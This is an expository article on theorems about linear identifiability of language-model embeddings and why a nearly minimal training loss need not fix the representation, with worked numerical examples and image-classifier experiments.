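# The gap between population-optimal theory and networks produced by finite training

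## The theorems and the six assumptions they need

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a property a human reader would recognise corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) collects examples, including sentiment and writing style. Since 2020 several groups have proved theorems that trace such directions to the prediction task itself. These theorems concern an ideal model whose predictions match the true probabilities of the text exactly, whereas real networks have a fixed size, a finite corpus and a limited training budget. Applying the theorems to a real network requires six assumptions that the theorems don't prove.

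### The softmax model

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019). The tokens so far make up the context, x, and the token that follows is y. For every context the network has to give each possible y a probability. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that a wide family of networks, GPT-2 and GPT-3 included, does this in the same final step. Every layer up to the last turns the context into a vector f(x), the embedding. The last layer stores one vector g(y) for each token, the unembedding. Their inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add up the results) is the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

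p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Divide the probabilities of two tokens and the denominator cancels, which leaves

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore a linear function of the embedding, however complicated the layers below. Roeder and colleagues build their proof on this linearity. Doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding changes no probability. More generally, the probabilities stay the same if an invertible matrix multiplies the embeddings and its inverse transpose multiplies the unembeddings. Prediction can therefore determine the embedding at most up to such a map. Linear identifiability is the theorem that two models with exactly the same probabilities differ only by such a map, given enough variety among tokens and contexts.

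### Cross-entropy and excess loss

Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(y | x), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The population loss is this average over the true distribution p of text, as opposed to the average over a particular training set. For a single context it splits in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

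The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model q from the true distribution p, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

If only two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then the entropy is 0.6109 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and the cross-entropy is 0.6325. The difference, 0.0216, is the KL divergence. An excess this small can accompany a sizeable error in the logits. Here the model's log-odds for the two tokens are 0.405, less than half the true value of 0.847.

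Averaging the identity over contexts shows that population loss equals entropy plus expected KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states it in this exact form for any model. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so the KL term cannot be isolated from a training curve, which shows only the sum of the two terms.

The average divergence can also be small when the divergence on rare contexts is large. An expected divergence of 0.001 nats is compatible with a divergence of one nat on a context that occurs once in a thousand. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that inferring a small error on every prompt from a small average divergence requires knowing how probable those prompts are.

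### Linear structure, and a score for comparing networks

The usual example of linear structure is gender in word pairs. If g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) point the same way, the model has a single direction for the step from male to female. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) define a yes-or-no concept as linearly represented when, for every pair that differs in that concept alone, the difference vector is a positive multiple of one fixed unit vector u. If the difference is 2u for queen and king and 3u for woman and man, then by the log-odds formula, moving an embedding one unit along u raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and those of "woman" over "man" by 3, in every context.

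The definition also applies to embeddings, where a pair consists of two contexts. A linear probe, a classifier that thresholds a weighted sum of the coordinates, can then be used to test whether the concept is linearly readable from the embedding. Even if the probe succeeds, the network's output may not depend on the direction defined by the probe's weights, so intervening on that direction may not remove the concept from the output. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction between linear readability and effect on the output from earlier work.

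Researchers often compare two networks using the mean canonical correlation, or mCCA. They run both networks on the same contexts, collect the embeddings and subtract each network's average embedding. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a weighted sum of the first network's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as highly as possible across contexts. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the ones before, until the dimensions run out. The mean of these correlations is 1 when one set of embeddings is an invertible linear transformation of the other, and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Because noisy, low-variance dimensions can produce high correlations by accident, Roeder and colleagues describe a version that first keeps only the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

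A linear map sends parallel vectors to parallel vectors, so if one network has linear structure for a concept and its mCCA with a second network is 1, the second has that structure too. The score can't show that either network has linear structure, since two networks could agree perfectly and both encode the concept along a curve. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the true variables that generated the data.

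### The optimum and the network that training produces

Discussions of what a network "converges to" often fail to distinguish three models. The population optimum has the lowest population loss of any model the chosen architecture can express. The training-set minimizer has the lowest average loss on the finite corpus. The third model is the network at which a training run actually stops, and it is the only one of the three that exists as a file on a disk.

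The two-token context can illustrate all of them at once. Suppose the class is too small to fit every context, and the best compromise gives the first token a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.70. In the corpus, the context occurs ten times, followed six times by the first token and four times by the second, so the training-set minimizer gives the first token 0.60. The training run starts at 0.50 and stops at 0.55.

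| Model | Probability of first token | Population loss (nats) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.70 | 0.6109 | |
| Population optimum | 0.65 | 0.6165 | 0.0056 (approximation error) |
| Training-set minimizer | 0.60 | 0.6325 | 0.0160 (estimation error) |
| Network at the end of the run | 0.55 | 0.6580 | 0.0256 (optimization error) |

The three errors add up to the excess loss, 0.0472 nats. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same decomposition for learning in general. The last entry, the optimization error, can be negative. If the run had come down towards 0.60 from above and stopped at 0.65, it would have predicted new text better than the exact minimizer does. Jiao and colleagues instead measure optimization error on the training loss, where it can't be negative, and the sum becomes an upper bound on the excess loss. The errors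 also depend on one another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, because it leaves more room to overfit.

Researchers have roughly measured how fast these errors shrink for language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted the loss as a constant plus one term that falls with the number of parameters and another that falls with the number of training tokens. The token term combines estimation and optimization error, since it covers both a finite sample and a finite number of training steps on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* quotes corrected exponents of about 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens. At those rates, cutting the parameter term to a tenth takes about 750 times as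 many parameters, and cutting the token term to a tenth takes about 540 times as many tokens. Under this fit, the excess loss shrinks steadily with scale but doesn't reach zero at any finite size.

All of these errors are "distances" between models only in the sense that they are differences in loss. Two networks with the same loss may have quite different embeddings.

### The transfer argument

The theorems are open about where they start. Roeder and colleagues describe their result as one that holds given unbounded data and a model that has converged. Reizinger and colleagues begin from a model that globally minimizes the expected loss. Liu and colleagues assume sufficient data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and proper optimization, and remark that these assumptions are standard in the field. Anyone who wants to apply such a theorem to a trained network needs something like the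 following, which may be called the transfer argument:

1. The model class contains the true distribution of the data.
2. The data are effectively unlimited.
3. Training reaches a global minimum of the loss.
4. A nearly minimal loss gives nearly the same representation as a minimal one.
5. The context determines the latent variables, the unobserved quantities (topic, gender, tone) that helped to generate the text.
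6. People use the model on inputs that the training distribution covers, with the weights that the stated objective produced.

If all six hold, the linear structure that the theorem derives for the ideal model is present in the real one, at least approximately.

Premise 1 is called realizability, and the theorems usually assume it. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) let f and g be any functions, so only the embedding dimension limits what the model can express. Jiao and colleagues report a construction for transformers in which a single layer can reproduce the true probabilities over all the relevant histories if its width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sequence length plus one. With 50,000 tokens and sequences of length ten, that is about 5 × 10⁵¹. A much smaller network may well be enough for real text, which is highly regular,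 but the construction provides no evidence for this.

Premises 1 to 3 set the three errors to zero. If they held exactly, premise 4 would be unnecessary, because the trained network would be the ideal one. Every real run leaves some excess loss, so the argument depends on premise 4. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this premise is false in general when KL divergence is the measure of closeness.

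Premise 5 concerns the text and would be in doubt even for a perfect model. Jiang and colleagues use the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which determines that the next word names a royal person but not the person's gender. Liu and colleagues measure this kind of ambiguity as one minus the probability, given the context, of the most likely combination of latent values. Their result on parallel differences between contexts holds in the limit where this measure goes to zero, but it would be at least 0.5 if king and queen were equally likely continuations. The ambiguity also changes the lowest attainable loss, which in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) depends on how many tokens of context the model can see. A model may therefore have no excess loss for its context length while the latent variable remains undetermined.

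The last premise concerns both the contexts and the weights. Contexts that never occur don't affect the population loss, so an optimal model can do anything on them. Jiao and colleagues therefore restrict their bounds to prompts that have positive probability under the training distribution and that fit, together with the response, within the training sequence length. A theorem about the minimizer of next-token loss describes a network at the end of that training, but companies commonly train a model further on other objectives before anyone uses it.

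Proofs or experiments bear on each of the six assumptions, so each can be tested separately. If an assumption is false, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, Jiang and colleagues proved that concepts have parallel difference vectors (after projecting out some directions that the proof can't control) if the model has learned certain log-odds exactly, a condition they consider too strict for language. They then simulated data from randomly generated concept graphs without enforcing the condition, and linear representations still appeared. They attribute this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, which tends towards solutions with aligned differences among those that fit the data.

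## What follows when the loss is exactly minimized

If the first three premises of the transfer argument hold exactly, the expected KL divergence is zero, so the network gives the true probabilities on every context that occurs, as does any other network that reaches the minimum. Roeder and colleagues asked how far the embeddings of two such networks can differ. Their theorem assumes very little about language and implies nothing about concepts such as gender or sentiment. Later theorems do imply results about concepts, but they require assumptions about how the text arises.

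### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Call the two networks (f, g) and (f′, g′), and let the embeddings of both have d dimensions. Choose any token y₀ as a pivot, and write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀). Equal probabilities imply equal log-ratios against the pivot, and each log-ratio is an inner product, so

f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y)

for every token y and every context x that occurs. Each of these equations compares one number, and an embedding has d of them. So choose d further tokens, y₁ to y_d. Let L be the square matrix whose columns are g₀(y₁) to g₀(y_d), and build L′ from the second network in the same way. The d equations stack into one:

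Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

If L has an inverse, this rearranges to

f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

M contains only unembeddings, so it is the same matrix for every context. A single linear map therefore connects the networks' embeddings, however many nonlinear layers each network has.

It remains to show that M is invertible. Roeder and colleagues get this by requiring L′ to be invertible too. Marconato and colleagues state a version with conditions on only one of the two networks, where the invertibility of M follows from the embeddings. Every f(x) is M times some vector, so if the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, M must have full rank. Substituting f = M f′ into the first equation then gives g₀′(y) = Mᵀ g₀(y) for every token, so the unembedding differences also match up to a linear map.

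The proof therefore needs d linearly independent unembedding differences and embeddings that span the space, which together make up the diversity condition. Getting d independent differences takes at least d + 1 tokens, and language models have more than enough. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 embedding dimensions and far more tokens than that. Roeder and colleagues call their form of the condition mild, because randomly initialized unembeddings violate it with probability zero.

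### An example in two dimensions

This example uses three tokens, "rain", "snow" and "sun", with "sun" as the pivot. The unembedding difference for "rain" is (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 1) in the second. For "snow" it is (0, 1) in both. The table lists the embeddings that produce the stated probabilities in each network.

| Context | Rain, snow, sun | First network, f | Second network, f′ |
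|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.69, 0) | (0.69, 0) |
| C | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | (0, 0.69) | (−0.69, 0.69) |
| D | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | (0.69, 0.69) | (0, 0.69) |

For context C, the log-ratio of "rain" to "sun" is 0, and that of "snow" to "sun" is log 2, or 0.69. The second network reproduces both: (−0.69, 0.69)·(1, 1) = 0 and (−0.69, 0.69)·(0, 1) = 0.69. Here the matrix M, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), turns every entry of the last column into the entry beside it.

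The steps from A to C and from B to D are parallel in both networks. Both steps equal (0, 0.69) in the first network and (−0.69, 0.69) in the second. But the four contexts form a square in the first network and a slanted parallelogram in the second, so angles can differ between optimal networks. Two concepts with perpendicular directions in one may have directions 135 degrees apart in another.

If the log-ratio of "snow" to "sun" is instead always twice that of "rain" to "sun", a network can fit the data with the differences (1, 0) and (2, 0). These lie on one line, so L has no inverse, and the second coordinate of the embedding has no effect on any probability. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for four contexts with first coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3 but differ in which steps between contexts are parallel. One network could set every second coordinate to zero, which makes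 the step from the first context to the second parallel to the step from the third to the fourth. Another could set the second coordinate to the square of the first, placing the contexts at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The same two steps are then (1, 1) and (1, 5), which aren't parallel.

### Equal predictions without diversity

Marconato and colleagues proved what remains true in such cases. Each embedding has a part that affects its inner products with the unembedding differences and a part that is perpendicular to all of those differences. The unembedding differences can be split in the same way. Two networks have the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts that affect the inner products. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Unlike the proof above, the theorem covers networks with different embedding dimensions.

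Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that matter the effective complexity. It is 2 in the table above and 1 in the modified example. All networks with the same probabilities share this number, because it equals the rank of the table of log-ratios with a row for each context and a column for each token. The diversity condition therefore depends on the data as well as the network. A network that fits the data exactly can satisfy the condition only if its embedding dimension equals this rank. A smaller dimension makes an exact fit impossible. If the dimension is larger, either the embeddings or the unembedding differences fail to span the space, and minimizing the loss doesn't determine which. If the unembedding differences of both networks still span the space, the first half of the proof holds and their embeddings are related by a linear transformation. Random initialization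 makes the differences span the space at the start of training, but a minimal loss doesn't require them to span it at the end.

### All or none

An invertible linear map preserves many linear properties, so a property found in one optimal network should appear in the others. Marconato and colleagues make this precise for a property called relational linearity. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The network computes one embedding for the text alone and another for the text followed by the question. It represents the question linearly if a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector a satisfy

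f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

for every text s, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can then reproduce the network's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" exactly.

Under the diversity condition, a second network with the same probabilities satisfies f = M f′. Substituting this gives the same kind of equation for f′, with M⁻¹AM in place of A and M⁻¹a in place of a. So if one network with these probabilities has the property, they all do. Without diversity, the result still holds if the directions involved lie in the parts of the space that affect predictions. Parallel differences between unembeddings are less robust, because without diversity they are guaranteed to stay parallel only within the part that affects predictions.

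None of this establishes that any network has a linear property in the first place. For unembeddings, Marconato and colleagues show exactly what would have to be true. The differences between "king" and "queen" and between "man" and "woman" are parallel, in the part that matters, if and only if

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = β · log [p(man | x) / p(woman | x)]

for every context x, with one nonzero constant β. For an optimal network this is a claim about the text. It is doubtful for real English, taken literally. In chess commentary, the position on the board changes the odds of "king" against "queen" and has little bearing on the odds of "man" against "woman". The equivalence doesn't depend on meaning either, so the theorem would apply equally to four strings of random characters whose probabilities happened to follow the same pattern. Marconato and colleagues leave for future work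 why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

They also point out that their theorem doesn't explain why parallel differences are visible in a common kind of plot, which projects embeddings or unembeddings onto the directions along which they vary most. If a network had large arbitrary components that don't affect predictions, those components would dominate the plot and hide the parallel lines. Since the lines are visible, the components must be small in the networks studied. Either the chosen dimension happens to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm favours solutions with small components for reasons that can't be derived from the probabilities alone.

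### When constant log-odds make concepts parallel

To explain where linear structure comes from, Jiang and colleagues begin with a model of text that has m concepts, each with two possible values. Each combination of values maps to its own token (the map is injective), so the token determines the value of every concept. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (gender). The context affects the next token's probability only through the concepts it fixes.

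The theorem concerns one concept, here gender, and the contexts that leave it open. Suppose that in all of them, the network's log-odds between any two tokens that differ only in gender equal the log-odds of the concept overall. If 60 per cent of tokens are male, that number is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The log-odds formula then gives

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = 0.405 = f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman))

for every context x that leaves gender open. Two vectors with the same inner product with all of these embeddings can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. Projected onto the subspace that the embeddings span, the two differences are therefore the same vector, and so they are parallel.

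For balanced concepts, the theorem holds trivially and provides no direction. If male and female tokens are equally common, for example, the constant is log 1 = 0 and both projected differences are zero. The difference between "king" and "queen" then lies in the part that the projection removed, which affects predictions only in contexts that determine gender. Jiang and colleagues exclude those contexts because one of the two tokens has probability zero there, which makes the log-odds undefined. They address those contexts in a separate theorem about gradient descent.

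Constant log-odds are a demanding assumption, because they require the same 60 per cent after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" as in a context about nurses. Jiang and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when the concepts are statistically independent. Even independence isn't enough for the theorem as they state it, because the theorem also constrains tokens that the context excludes. In their model, a context that specifies royalty gives "man" and "woman" a true probability of zero, so the true ratio between them is undefined. Minimizing the loss drives both of the network's probabilities towards zero but doesn't force their log-odds to take the required value.

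The proven result is weaker for concepts that depend on one another. Suppose a concept is independent of all the others once the values of k neighbouring concepts are known. If the network has the right log-odds in contexts that determine those values, the projected differences for the concept lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. With no neighbours, that subspace is a single line. With three it can have eight dimensions, and with ten the bound is 1,024, which exceeds the dimension of the smallest GPT-2's representation space.

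For simplicity, they assume that each combination of concepts has exactly one token, and they note that this might fail in real language models. The assumption also limits the number of concepts. Since m concepts have 2ᵐ combinations, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has room for at most 15 concepts.

### Linear in the true variables

Another theorem connects the whole embedding to the variables behind the data. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, describe each input by a vector z of n latent variables, which can be continuous. They assume that the input determines z and that the true label probabilities are softmax(W\*z) for some matrix W\*, so the log-odds between any two labels are linear in z. Some changes in z may not affect the label probabilities. The number of independent directions that do affect them is n′, the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row from every row.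 The network turns the input into m activations, h(z), and a readout matrix U turns these into logits.

If m is at least n′, every global minimizer of the population loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with Uν(z) = 0,

where the matrix A has rank n′. The activations are thus a linear function of the true variables plus a component with no effect on the output. That component may be nonlinear, like the squared coordinate in the weather example.

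The proof is the same as for the comparison of two networks, with z in place of the second embedding. A network with enough dimensions can match the true probabilities, so every minimizer matches them. Its log-ratios then equal the true ones, and solving those equations for the embedding gives a linear function of z in every direction that affects the log-ratios. (The condition Uν(z) = 0 also requires the rows of U to average to zero. The loss doesn't enforce this, but without it ν can only add the same amount to every logit, which changes no probability.) Zhou and Klindt prove that the best solution is generically nonlinear when the network has fewer than n′ dimensions.

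A linear probe can fail to recover z even when the activations are linear in z. When n′ is smaller than n, A compresses n variables into n′ dimensions, so no linear readout can fully recover them. In simulations of this case, ordinary linear regression from the activations recovered only about n′/n of z's variance. A regression method that exploits sparsity (only a few variables were nonzero at a time) recovered nearly all of it.

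The theorem's linear conclusion also depends on a linear assumption about the data. Zhou and Klindt derive that assumption for one family of examples. Suppose two equally common labels each generate two positive variables, z₁ and z₂, from exponential distributions, with rates 1 and 2 for the first label and 2 and 1 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the first label against the second are z₁ − z₂, which is linear.

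The assumption fails for other variables, such as the hour of the day. Suppose the log-odds of "breakfast" against "dinner" follow a daily cycle described by the sine and cosine of the hour. The theorem then applies to the sine and cosine, and an optimal network represents the hours along a circle, or an ellipse after a linear map. Marconato and colleagues mention that researchers have observed circular representations of tokens in trained models. Exact optimality is compatible with both circles and straight lines, depending on how the variable affects the probabilities.

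### Agreement between networks and agreement with the world

Nelson and colleagues separate these conclusions by distinguishing statistical from structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability up to linear maps requires an invertible linear map between the representations of any two minimizers of the population loss. Structural identifiability up to linear maps requires such a map from every minimizer's representation to the same unobserved variable u that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if invertible linear maps relate two networks' representations to u, one also relates the representations to each other.

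| Theorem | Assumptions about the data | Conclusion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Enough variety for the diversity condition | Embeddings agree up to a linear map | Statistical |
| Marconato and colleagues | None about latent variables | The parts that affect predictions agree up to linear maps | Statistical |
| Jiang and colleagues | Binary concepts, one token per combination, constant log-odds | Differences for a concept are parallel within a subspace | Structural in part |
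| Zhou and Klindt | Inputs determine the variables; log-odds are linear in them | The part that affects predictions is linear in the variables | Structural for that part |

Jiang and colleagues' theorem is only partly structural, because it relates unembeddings to a concept but does not recover the concept's value from a context's embedding. Zhou and Klindt's theorem meets the full definition for z when m, n and n′ are equal, because A is then invertible and ν vanishes. With extra dimensions, two minimizers can differ in ν, so their complete activations need not even be statistically identifiable up to linear maps.

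Researchers can test statistical identifiability by training a network twice and comparing the results, as Roeder and colleagues did. Testing structural identifiability requires the true variables, which researchers have for simulated data but not for natural text.

As Nelson and colleagues point out, the earlier results for language models apply only to the vector just before the softmax, where the path to the logits is linear. Representations in earlier layers are much less constrained. Suppose the remaining layers compute the final embedding as G(r) from an intermediate representation r. Another network could produce φ(r) instead, where φ is any invertible nonlinear function, and its remaining layers could undo φ before applying G. The final embedding and all the probabilities would stay the same, but a straight line in the old representation may become a curve in the new one. Ruling this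 out requires a restriction on the layers in between. Nelson and colleagues, for example, limit how much these layers stretch distances and derive approximate agreement from that limit. Much of the experimental evidence for linear structure comes from these intermediate layers. For instance, Marconato and colleagues cite support for relational linearity from the hidden layers of transformers, which their theorem doesn't cover.

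## Why a nearly minimal loss does not fix the representation

Premise 4 of the transfer argument is that networks with nearly equal predictions have nearly the same representation. Nielsen and colleagues disproved it by constructing pairs of networks whose predictions have an arbitrarily small KL divergence but whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. Their construction requires at least two embedding dimensions and a vocabulary with more tokens than dimensions.

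### Rearranging four words on a circle

A two-dimensional example with four words shows how the construction works. Suppose "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" are equally common, and every context clearly indicates one of them. The original network places their unembeddings at the four compass points of a circle of radius ρ. Each context's embedding has length 1 and points towards the unembedding of the correct word.

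The rearranged network is a copy that swaps the unembeddings of "woman" and "man". It also moves the representations of contexts where each word is likely to come next along with that word's unembedding.

| Contexts that call for | Embedding in the original network | Embedding in the rearranged network |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| queen | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| woman | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
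| man | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

No linear map turns the middle column into the last one. A linear map that leaves (1, 0) in place must also leave (−1, 0) in place, but the "woman" contexts have moved from there to (0, −1).

The swap also destroys the linear structure for gender. In the original network, the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are both (−1, 1). In the rearranged network, the second step is (1, −1), the opposite direction. A linear probe can recover gender from the original embeddings because the first coordinate exceeds the second only for male words. After the swap, the male words lie east and west and the female words north and south, so no straight line separates them. A line still separates royalty from commoners. The mCCA between the two networks is therefore 0.5, the mean of a correlation of 1 for rank and 0 for the remaining direction.

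The predictions barely differ. After a "king" context, both networks give "king" the logit ρ and "queen" the logit 0. The original gives "man" 0 and "woman" −ρ, while the rearranged network gives them −ρ and 0. The KL divergence is

ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ),

and by symmetry it is the same for the other three kinds of context. It equals 0.129 nats at ρ = 3 and 0.00007 nats at ρ = 12. The embeddings don't depend on ρ, so the mCCA stays at 0.5 throughout.

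If the original network generates the text, Premise 1 holds exactly, and the KL divergence equals the rearranged network's excess loss. Every exact minimizer is a linear transformation of the original network, so it has a linear direction for gender. At ρ = 12, the rearranged network's loss is within 0.00007 nats of the minimum, but the network has no such direction.

### The general proof and a simulation

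Nielsen and colleagues prove the result for any number of dimensions from two up. All unembeddings have length ρ, and the embedding of each context makes a smaller angle with one token's unembedding than with any other. A second network permutes the unembeddings and moves the clusters of embeddings accordingly. Each embedding keeps its length, c, and its angle to the favoured token. That token's probability is

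1 / (1 + Σ exp[cρ(cos θ_y − cos θ_top)]),

where the sum runs over the other tokens y, θ_y is the angle between the embedding and token y, and θ_top is the angle to the favoured token. Every exponent is negative, so as ρ grows the probability goes to 1 in both networks.

For every other token, the KL divergence contains the token's probability times the log of the ratio between the networks' probabilities. The log-ratio can grow no faster than 4cρ, while the probability shrinks exponentially in ρ, so their product goes to zero.

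This argument treats one context at a time, but the average over contexts also goes to zero if there are finitely many contexts, as there are for a language model with a fixed context length. Contexts near the border between two clusters slow the convergence because the cosines there are almost equal.

Borders cause a further difficulty for images, which vary continuously. Two nearly identical images on either side of a border can end up far apart after the permutation. Nielsen and colleagues note that if both embedding functions give different inputs different vectors, at least one of the functions in their construction must be discontinuous, whereas ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions. The problem does not arise for text because contexts are discrete.

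They also simulated the construction in two dimensions. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle, sampled embeddings near them, permuted the labels, and then lengthened the unembeddings step by step.

| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | mCCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
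| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 9,000 while the embeddings remain linearly unrelated. The mCCA is lower than in the four-word example because a more thorough permutation leaves no shared direction. Five words evenly spaced around a circle are enough for this. Both correlations are zero if the rearranged network puts the words at every second position, following the order in which one draws a five-pointed star.

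### Why improbable tokens matter

KL divergence multiplies each log-ratio by the token's probability, so errors on tokens that are very unlikely to come next barely affect it. At ρ = 12, after a "king" context, the log-odds of "man" against "woman" are 12 in the original network and −12 in the rearranged one, so the odds differ by a factor of more than 20 billion. This difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence because the two words together have a probability of about six in a million.

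In the proof of linear identifiability, however, the equations that determine the embedding give the log-ratio of a token with a probability of one in a billion as much weight as that of a likely token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trace the failure to this mismatch. They also prove that a lower limit on every token's probability rules out the failure, though the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful in typical cases.

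A large vocabulary allows many such errors, since most contexts make nearly all of its tokens very unlikely. Suppose a token's true probability is 10⁻⁸ and a network gives it 10⁻⁶, with the other probabilities scaled down to compensate. The token's log-odds against every other token are then wrong by 4.6, but the KL divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

### Data with one label per input

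If each input in a dataset has only one label, the labels have no entropy given the inputs, and the cross-entropy can come arbitrarily close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues show in a corollary that two networks can then both approach zero loss while their embeddings remain linearly unrelated. In the four-word example, with one certain continuation for each context, both networks have a loss of 2 log(1 + e^−ρ), which is 0.097 nats at ρ = 3 and 0.00001 at ρ = 12. Because this holds at every ρ, the loss gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

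No network reaches a loss of exactly zero on such data, because the softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1. The linear identifiability theorem therefore has no exact minimizer to apply to. Training can only approach zero loss, and it can do so with the words in either order.

Many image datasets have one label per input. Similarly, most long contexts in a text corpus occur only once, so the corpus records a single continuation for each. A language model with almost no loss on its corpus has memorized it, but its population loss can't be close to zero because many contexts have several plausible continuations.

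Ambiguous contexts can rule out some of the bad arrangements. Suppose that in a few contexts the next word must be male but can have either rank, so "king" and "man" each have a probability of 0.5. In the original network these words are neighbours, and an embedding that points southeast raises both logits. In the rearranged network they lie at opposite points, so any embedding that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. The best embedding is then (0, 0), which gives all four words a probability of 0.25 and a loss log 2, or 0.69 nats, above the minimum. If one context in a hundred is ambiguous in this way, the rearranged network has an excess loss of about 0.007 nats that longer unembeddings can't remove.

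How far premise 4 fails for real text thus depends partly on how many tokens are plausible continuations of ambiguous contexts. The theorem doesn't settle this, because in its construction the probability of a single continuation approaches 1 in every context.

### Ten image classifiers

The networks in the simulation were built by hand. To see what training produces, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "truck", "ship" and "frog". Each classifier used a ResNet18, a standard image network, to compute two-dimensional embeddings. The classifiers differed only in their random seeds.

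In every run, images of the same class formed clusters, but the order of the clusters varied. In one of two runs compared in detail, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mCCA was only 0.55.

Automobiles were next to trucks and cats next to dogs in all ten runs, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. In four others, frogs lay between airplanes and birds. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating classes with very similar images would hurt performance, but that the network can arrange other classes in several equally good ways. Ambiguous contexts in text would similarly constrain how a vocabulary is arranged.

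The theorem's main claim concerns networks with a small KL divergence between them, and the experiment doesn't test it. The divergence between these two networks was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, nearly as large as their losses. Neither network was close to zero loss either, since guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a loss of 2.30. The result is evidence that equally good networks can have different representations, but it doesn't show what happens when their predictions nearly agree. The score of 0.55 also comes from only one of the 45 possible pairs from ten runs.

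Two dimensions is an extreme case as well. Ten clusters in a plane tend to form a ring, where each has two neighbours, so each network places them in a particular order. In nine dimensions, ten cluster centres can all be equally far from one another, and swapping them in any way is then a rotation or reflection, which is linear. Language models have many more dimensions, but also many more tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has about 65 tokens per dimension, while this experiment has five classes per dimension. GPT-2's tokens therefore can't all be equally far apart, and most ways of swapping them would not be linear.

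### Whether training finds such pairs

The theorem proves only that bad pairs exist. Gradient descent doesn't search for them, and they could be so rare among trained networks that premise 4 holds in practice. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues note that other researchers have observed linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, and they suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause. In their 2025 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks also had more similar representations.

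Bad pairs may not be rare. If the data don't determine which classes should be next to each other, the random starting weights may decide the order, and two runs will often differ. The varying position of the frogs fits this explanation. The problem also occurs in more than two dimensions. When Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 50-dimensional embeddings to minimize the KL divergence from a teacher network, the mCCA with the teacher was only about 0.52.

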